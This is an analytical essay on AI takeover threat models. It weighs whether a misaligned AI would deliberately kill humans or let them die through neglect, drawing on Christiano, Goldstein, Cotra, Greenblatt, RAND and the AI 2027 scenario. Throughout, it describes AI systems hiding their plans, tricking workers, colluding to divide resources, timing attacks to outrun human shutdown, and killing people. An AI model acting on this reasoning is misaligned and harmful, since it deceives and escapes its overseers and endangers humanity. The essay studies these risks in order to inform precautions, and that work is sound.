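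The burden of policing people would depend on the AI's energy supply. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If policing each person took another 100 watts, policing eight billion people would take 800 billion watts. That is nearly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, so it would be a heavy burden for an AI that still ran on today's power stations. It would be trivial for an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors, because it is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

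Christiano agrees with Shulman about the scale. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to far less than one in a billion. But policing people takes resources every year, whereas killing them takes resources only once, so a completely indifferent AI might still prefer to kill them.

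### Self-defence during a takeover

An AI that had not finished taking over would face a more immediate danger, because people could cut its power, destroy its data centres or retrain it. Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill many people at this stage, either to carry out a threat it had made to get them to back down, or because it had no other way to make sure they were harmless. Killing would help the AI only if it could act before people shut it down and the machines it needed survived the fighting.

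Even then, both sides might do better to settle. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. Suppose that the two sides are competing for resources worth 100, that the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, and that a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 50 to the AI and 30 to people. A settlement that gave the AI 60 and people 40 would be better for both.

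Goldstein expects such settlements to be unusually hard to reach. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 70 by fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. The AI may also be growing stronger. If people expect its chance of winning to rise from 60 to 95 per cent within a year, they know it could soon demand nearly everything, and they may prefer to fight at once. An AI that foresees this may attack first.

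A war of this kind might also be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's civilians and cities, but an AI may have none of its own to protect. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, which would make a settlement easier to reach and trust.

He does not apply the model to an AI that is vastly stronger than people. Someone who steps on an anthill has no need to bargain with the ants or kill them in self-defence, because they are too weak to do him serious harm. An AI that had become that strong might still destroy people for their land or energy, but it would no longer have much reason to fear them.

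### Wars between AI systems

In the wars between AI systems that Christiano fears most, many of the dead would be bystanders killed by the damage from rapid industrial expansion. An AI might also deliberately attack people because they were repairing a rival's power stations or defending a mine it needed immediately.

This is worthwhile only if the AI has a rival of roughly equal strength and people hold something that could affect the outcome soon. An AI that is far ahead can work around them. So can one that has made peace with its rivals, although peace between AI systems would not guarantee people anything. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that several AI systems could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

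People might be useful allies in such a war as well as targets. An AI that massacred them would give the survivors a strong reason to help its enemy.

### Reasons to leave people alone

An AI also takes a risk by starting a war with people who are not yet fighting it. It could lose the officials who defend it and the engineers who keep it running, and people who had doubted the warnings about AI would believe them. Armed survivors could destroy equipment that takes years to replace. These setbacks would matter a great deal to an AI that was still growing, but hardly at all to one with factories throughout the solar system.

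Some people argue that AI systems would not need to take over. The systems could become far richer than people by selling their work legally, whereas an attempt to seize power might fail. They would have little reason to kill people, who would be too weak to threaten them. AI systems might also want secure property rights to protect themselves when newer systems make them obsolete too.

This argument is strongest while no group of AI systems can be sure of winning. Its weakness is that AI systems could protect each other's property without protecting anyone else's, much as California's courts did for settlers in the 1850s. AI systems might also fail to get rich, because companies could train competing systems and drive down the price of their work. They would then have more to gain from a takeover.

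The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez expects even a powerful AI whose goals conflict with people's to cooperate with them, avoid them or ignore them, because that is how most species treat each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves roam among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. People could try to wipe out jellyfish, but they find it easier to swim somewhere else, and they hardly think about plankton. He argues that greater power would make killing easier, but also cooperation and avoidance, so it gives no reason to expect killing to become more common.

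He is right that power alone doesn't determine which option takes the least effort. But plankton and jellyfish can't build a rival to humanity or switch people off, so his examples leave out the main strategic reasons for killing. Most of them also come from the sea, where people seldom want the space. On land, as he acknowledges, people have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning them any harm.

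### Australia's camels

Inattention may also last only until the neglected population gets in the way. Importers brought 10,000 to 20,000 camels from India to Australia between 1840 and 1907, according to PIRSA's *Feral camels*, a page from South Australia's primary industries department. The camels carried goods across the dry interior. Motor vehicles replaced them in the 1920s, and owners released many into the wild. DPIRD's *Feral camel*, from the Western Australian government, reports that releases there continued into the 1930s.

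Releasing a camel saved its owner the trouble of feeding it. Camels could live off desert country that few people wanted, so neglect did not kill them. Early monitoring was "haphazard at best", according to a code of practice on the pest-control website PestSmart, and their numbers eventually passed 300,000. They competed with livestock and native animals for food, especially in droughts, and they broke fences, fouled waterholes and damaged Aboriginal cultural sites.

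Western Australia now classes camels as agricultural pests under a 2007 Act. In February 2010 the federal government signed a four-year agreement with Ninti One, the organisation that ran the *Australian Feral Camel Management Project*, to reduce camel numbers around important wildlife refuges. By late 2013 the project had removed more than 160,000 camels, by culling them or taking them for commercial use. Culls have continued in South Australia, where numbers rise after good rains. According to the Alinytjara Wiluṟara Landscape Board's *Large feral herbivores*, staff there release some camels with tracking collars and use the data to find the herds.

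For most of a century it was easiest to ignore the camels, and they were culled when they began to damage things that people valued, which didn't require anyone to hate them. An AI could likewise leave people alone while that was easiest, then start killing them without hatred when they threatened something it valued. It might also stop short of extermination, just as the Australian project aimed to thin out the herds at particular sites. A powerful AI could perhaps fence people off instead, which would be impractical for camels across a desert. However, people would be far more dangerous than camels if the AI left them to recover, because they could work out what was happening and organise against it.

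### While machines still need people

An AI that needs people to keep it running has a strong reason not to kill them all until its machines can replace them, because it would soon stop working too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems clearly could not yet survive and grow without people. She asks when they could do so if every human suddenly died. Their robots would have to maintain the power stations, mine quartz pure enough for chips, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the circuits and build new data centres.

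Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, and might do so within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), agree that the humanoid robots companies already make by the thousand are not very useful. Cotra mainly blames their software. Lee adds that their hands are clumsy and that they must become much more durable and easier to repair. He also points out that chip factories depend on thousands of workers who know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. He thinks that if these workers all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

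Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's experience of robotics is a good reason to expect delays, but some of his evidence concerns profit, such as a firm whose delivery robots worked well six years ago but still aren't everywhere, partly because the margins are thin. An AI preparing to live without people would not need its robots to make money.

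Dependence on human workers would not necessarily protect everyone. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to keep an AI civilisation running, if robots did most of the physical work and the AI directed the human workers through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be on site at each mine and each broken cable. But even fifty million people would be less than 1 per cent of humanity. The British authorities in wartime Calcutta arranged cheap food for the workers they needed while labourers starved in the countryside, and an AI could likewise provide only for the people it needed. Killing everyone else would still be risky, since the workers might refuse to continue and the AI would have no one to replace them.

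Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly rule the world while it still depended on people for essential physical jobs, and that it could trick or force some of them into building the machines that would replace them.

The danger of deliberate killing rises once the machines an AI depends on can maintain themselves. The AI can then survive without people, but they may still have armies, data centres and other AI systems on their side. If the AI is growing stronger every month, it still has a reason to wait, because people will become less able to hurt it. It has a reason to attack early if it thinks that people are about to discover its plans or that a rival is catching up.

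### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario written as a forecast, and the killing comes late in it. In one of its two endings, an American company and the US government decide not to slow down AI development. In late 2027 the company's AI, Agent-5, could perhaps launch an open coup, but it decides not to because people might still manage to "pull the plug". Instead, it gains influence by giving politicians and generals excellent advice.

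During 2028 Agent-5 directs the construction of new factories, many of them staffed by people who have lost other jobs. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. The leading Chinese AI has different goals, but neither system wants to fight the other. In 2029 they persuade their governments to replace them both with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The two systems design it to serve their own goals, though people believe it will serve everyone.

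By now most people live comfortably on a basic income, and they know they could not win a fight against the machines. Consensus-1 waits anyway, because more power makes success more certain. In early 2030 its factories run out of room and, with official permission, start spreading onto land where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then finds them "too much of an impediment" and kills them. In a shorter summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI also waits until it has built enough robots.

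The order of events is plausible, since Consensus-1 doesn't kill people while it needs their factories or fears their response. But by 2030 it has no rival and people cannot stop it, so fear explains very little of why it kills them. An AI that killed out of fear would have struck sooner, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, when its robots could barely manage alone and people could still fight back. Consensus-1 kills people mainly because they occupy land it wants, as settlers killed Native people in northern California. On Christiano's estimates it would gain almost nothing by this, so even slight concern for people might have been enough for it to keep building around them.

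## Whether the difference changes who survives

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way. If it had ignored them and kept building, they might have died anyway. The difference between killing and neglect matters to the people involved if it changes what share of them die, whether anyone survives, how long they have to resist or be rescued, or which precautions could help them. In the Warsaw ghetto, the change from hunger to deportation made people die faster and raised the share who died.

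### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people then alive. The second figure is an average over all the outcomes he considers possible, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Both figures assume that a takeover has happened, so they don't measure the overall chance of dying from AI.

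He counts an outcome as extinction if every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. People the AI alters beyond recognition without their consent count as dead, but people who agree to become digital copies do not.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Share of people expected to die |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | Not given, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
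| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent. He gives a 20 per cent chance that this motive would be too weak, because the AI might be impatient, caught in a race with other AI systems, or careless about tiny goals. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so the AI spares people in roughly 70 per cent of cases. He raises that figure a little because the AI might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Extinction adds 15 percentage points to the expected share of humanity killed, other large disasters add about 7, and smaller ones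 add about 7.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to kill people rather than be indifferent to them. He considers it possible because people feature so prominently in an AI's training that it might acquire strange preferences about them. He is least certain about the takeover itself, which he thinks could kill most people or almost nobody.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. This sum is slightly too high because the causes can overlap. If they were independent, the total chance would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22 per cent. In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. He doesn't show how he reached 35 per cent, but his other figures imply something close to it. They imply that when neither expansion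 nor the takeover leads to extinction, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people and the takeover about 21 per cent, and a wish to kill adds a few more.

Half of the deaths that Greenblatt expects from expansion occur in cases where everyone dies, compared with a fifth of those he expects from the takeover. On his numbers, neglect is more likely than strategic killing to leave no survivors. This may be because an AI that kills for strategic reasons can stop once people are no longer dangerous, whereas growing industry keeps taking what they need. But not all of his expansion deaths are from neglect, because they also include people the AI kills for being slightly in its way.

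None of these inputs is based on data. Greenblatt calls them "pretty low-effort notes" and doubts that moderate disagreement about them should change what anyone does.

### Rival estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. In the discussion that followed *But why would the AI kill us?*, though, Soares said he was not highly confident of this, since a remnant of humanity might survive, perhaps in a zoo kept by aliens. Christiano thought the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover was closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

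Much of this disagreement is about Greenblatt's 85 per cent. One reader on the Redwood Research site found the argument reasonable but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, mostly because the AI might keep people alive to trade with aliens later. If 15 per cent replaces 85 in Greenblatt's calculation and his other estimates stay the same, people are spared in only 12 per cent of cases instead of 68.

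Another commenter puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent of humanity. The underlying forecast covers superintelligence in general, whether or not it takes over: a 29 per cent chance that nearly everyone dies, with at most a few people kept as if in a zoo; an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent die; and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. The commenter doesn't show how these lead to 89 per cent, but the figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second: (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89. That would exclude any takeover in which fewer than 1 per cent die. If takeovers without deaths made up ten of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to about 70 per cent.

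The commenter thinks that intermediate outcomes are rare because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. The commenter compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The point about resistance is good, since hungry people in Round Valley also came into conflict with settlers who then killed them. But it applies mainly while people can still fight, and under Greenblatt's definition of a takeover they have effectively no power. The airliner comparison is weaker because famines often kill an intermediate share of a population. The Irish famine, for example, killed about one person in eight.

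In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff starts from past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the spread of a more capable species or the growth of governments. From averages, he estimates a 0.03 to 4 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. He also estimates that AI would control 16 to 26 per cent of the resources now available to people. These estimates don't assume a takeover, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's, but they suggest that people are much more likely to lose resources than to die out.

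His figures for newly dominant species don't show this gap. On average, about 6.7 per cent of other species died out and the newcomers took about 6.0 per cent of resources. The gap comes partly from classes such as governments and companies, which control a great deal but are made up of people and could not outlive them. An AI that could maintain itself would be more like the new species in this respect. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and his averages depend heavily on which comparisons he trusts most.

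### When both routes end in extinction

Suppose that an AI is completely indifferent to people, has all the power and wants as much land and energy as it can get. If people are a nuisance and killing them takes few resources, it kills them. Otherwise it uses up what they live on, and they die later. In the earlier rule, the comparison between *k* and (*q* + *h*)*T* determines how and when people die, but neither quantity gives the AI a reason to keep them alive.

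People might escape this if the AI wanted very little. Greenblatt doubts this possibility makes much difference, because the AI's other activities could also kill people as a side effect.

Neglect would probably still give people more time than deliberate killing. In French hospitals, time saved lives because doctors could use it to persuade officials. If an AI were completely indifferent and had all the power, people could not persuade or overthrow it, so more time would not improve their chance of rescue. Even so, ten more years of life for eight billion people would be worth a great deal, so someone who expects extinction either way still has reason to prefer neglect.

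### What slight concern can prevent

The two routes lead to different outcomes if the AI cares slightly about people. Greenblatt thinks extremely weak concern could prevent most deaths from the AI's expansion, because sparing people would require giving up so little, but would do little to stop killing that helps the AI take over.

An AI might spare people during its expansion but kill them during its takeover. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it would give up a millionth of everything it could ever own to keep people alive. If sparing them during its expansion meant giving up a billionth, it would spare them. But if killing most people during the takeover would raise its chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, sparing them would reduce what it could expect to own by a hundredth of the total, which is ten thousand times what it is willing to give up. It would still kill them even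 if it were willing to give up a thousandth, which is roughly where Greenblatt begins to call the motive large.

After taking over, the same AI would have no strategic reason to kill the survivors, and its slight concern would be enough to protect them. Slight concern may therefore do more to prevent extinction than to reduce deaths during the takeover.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. An AI that had to give up a galaxy to preserve Earth might likewise take the galaxy every time, even if it had a billion others.

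Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that is actually willing to give up a little to keep people alive, not one with a mild preference that a galaxy easily outweighs. He thinks such willingness is fairly natural. He says even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep people. The reader answers that thinking in shares suits people and committees better than AI systems trained by trial and error.

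The objection makes Greenblatt's 85 per cent figure look less secure. Sparing people would take only a small share of the AI's resources, but that protects them only if the AI judges the loss relative to everything it has, or if it has scruples about killing that extra galaxies can't outweigh. People often think in both ways, but nobody knows whether a superintelligent AI would.

### When the AI's power is limited

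An AI with limited power might kill more people but would be less able to kill everyone. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of humanity because it would have more trouble ensuring victory otherwise. It might also kill most people after a partial victory to make its position safer. Failed takeover attempts could be deadly too. Having more rogue systems also makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death. But a weak AI might spare people because it needed human allies.

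Limited power also makes neglect more like past famines. If an AI controlled one continent and used its farmland for machines, people elsewhere could still grow food, send it to the hungry, take in refugees, or attack the AI. A population slowly losing its farmland also has time to organise while the AI is still vulnerable.

### How people survived earlier famines

Some people survived neglect in the past because they could leave, as about a million did from Ireland. Others received help from outside, or eventually from the officials who had neglected them. Many fed themselves, like the Bengali peasants who grew their own rice and the French who had gardens or relatives in the countryside.

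Each of these depended on some land or food that those in power had not taken, because refugees need somewhere to go and relief has to come from someone with food to spare. If an AI used the whole planet's surface, people could not flee to a country beyond its control. Help could come only from the AI, another AI, or some other power that the AI hoped to trade with. People might feed themselves in shelters for a while, but the shelters would need energy that the AI could also take.

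In all the historical cases, those in power needed roughly the same environment as their victims. A landlord who cleared tenants for cattle needed rain and sunlight to grow grass, and tenants who found another plot could still plant potatoes. Machines could work in air that nobody could breathe and at temperatures that would kill every crop, so an AI could ruin the environment for people without harming itself.

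In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility, but they hold claims of extinction to a stricter standard. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people could not intervene, survive, adapt or preserve what they need. An all-powerful AI diverting all of the planet's resources seems to meet that standard. Diverting most farmland does not, because a small population could live on what was left. Survivors might still lose all influence over their future, and Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as a separate kind of existential catastrophe.

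### RAND on intent

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research institute RAND, concludes that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*). If that were true in general, neglect could kill billions of people but would always leave some alive.

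Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

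The team found that extinction would be very hard to cause but could not rule it out. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer accepts that somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He also points out that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so the AI would have to keep pursuing extinction after society had collapsed.

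This is a good argument against accidental extinction while people still run the world, but it is much weaker after a takeover. According to The Sociable's account of the study, extreme heating of the planet would require intent because the culprit would have to hide the work from human observers. An AI with effectively all power would have nobody to hide from, so it could heat the planet with its factories and continue simply because it had no reason to stop.

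Whether numbers and distance protect people also depends on the kind of threat. Scattered communities can survive a disaster that passes or misses some of them, but being scattered doesn't protect them if everyone permanently loses sunlight or a bearable climate. RAND's conclusion covers only the three scenarios it examined, none of which resembles an AI that takes over and then uses the whole planet for something else.

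The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could take control in a similar way and, if it wanted extinction, bring it about later by any means and at any speed. The diversion argument goes further because it doesn't require the AI to want extinction.

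The Rotterdam example also suggests that a takeover need not kill many people, which fits the lower end of Greenblatt's range. Afterwards, the occupiers treated Jewish psychiatric patients differently from other psychiatric patients, which shows that what happened to the Dutch depended on what the occupiers wanted.

### Precautions

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that strongly heat the planet, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would help mainly against a weak AI or a failed takeover, because they make it harder to kill large numbers of people. They could save many lives even if a stronger AI took over later, a possibility that Greenblatt also mentions.

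Preparation has similar limits, because emergency plans are useful only while people still control enough of the world to carry them out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a robot insurgency, in which participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand damage, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments and developers should build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

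Some defences could also backfire. Weapons make people harder to kill, but they also give an AI more reason to strike first. Food stores and shelters make people harder to kill or starve without making them much more dangerous to the AI. An AI that is almost strong enough to win might respond very differently to weapons than to food stores and shelters.

Preventing deaths from industrial expansion requires different precautions. If Greenblatt is right about how few resources it would take to spare people, giving AI systems even weak concern for existing people could save most of humanity. Developers would have to ensure that this concern persisted as the systems became more capable. Even then, it would offer little protection during a struggle for power.

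Preventing a takeover would protect people from both killing and neglect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI until developers can proceed safely, while people keep using existing safe systems. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain risk. The disagreement is about how likely a takeover is and how much people would lose from a delay, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on whether an AI would kill people or let them die.
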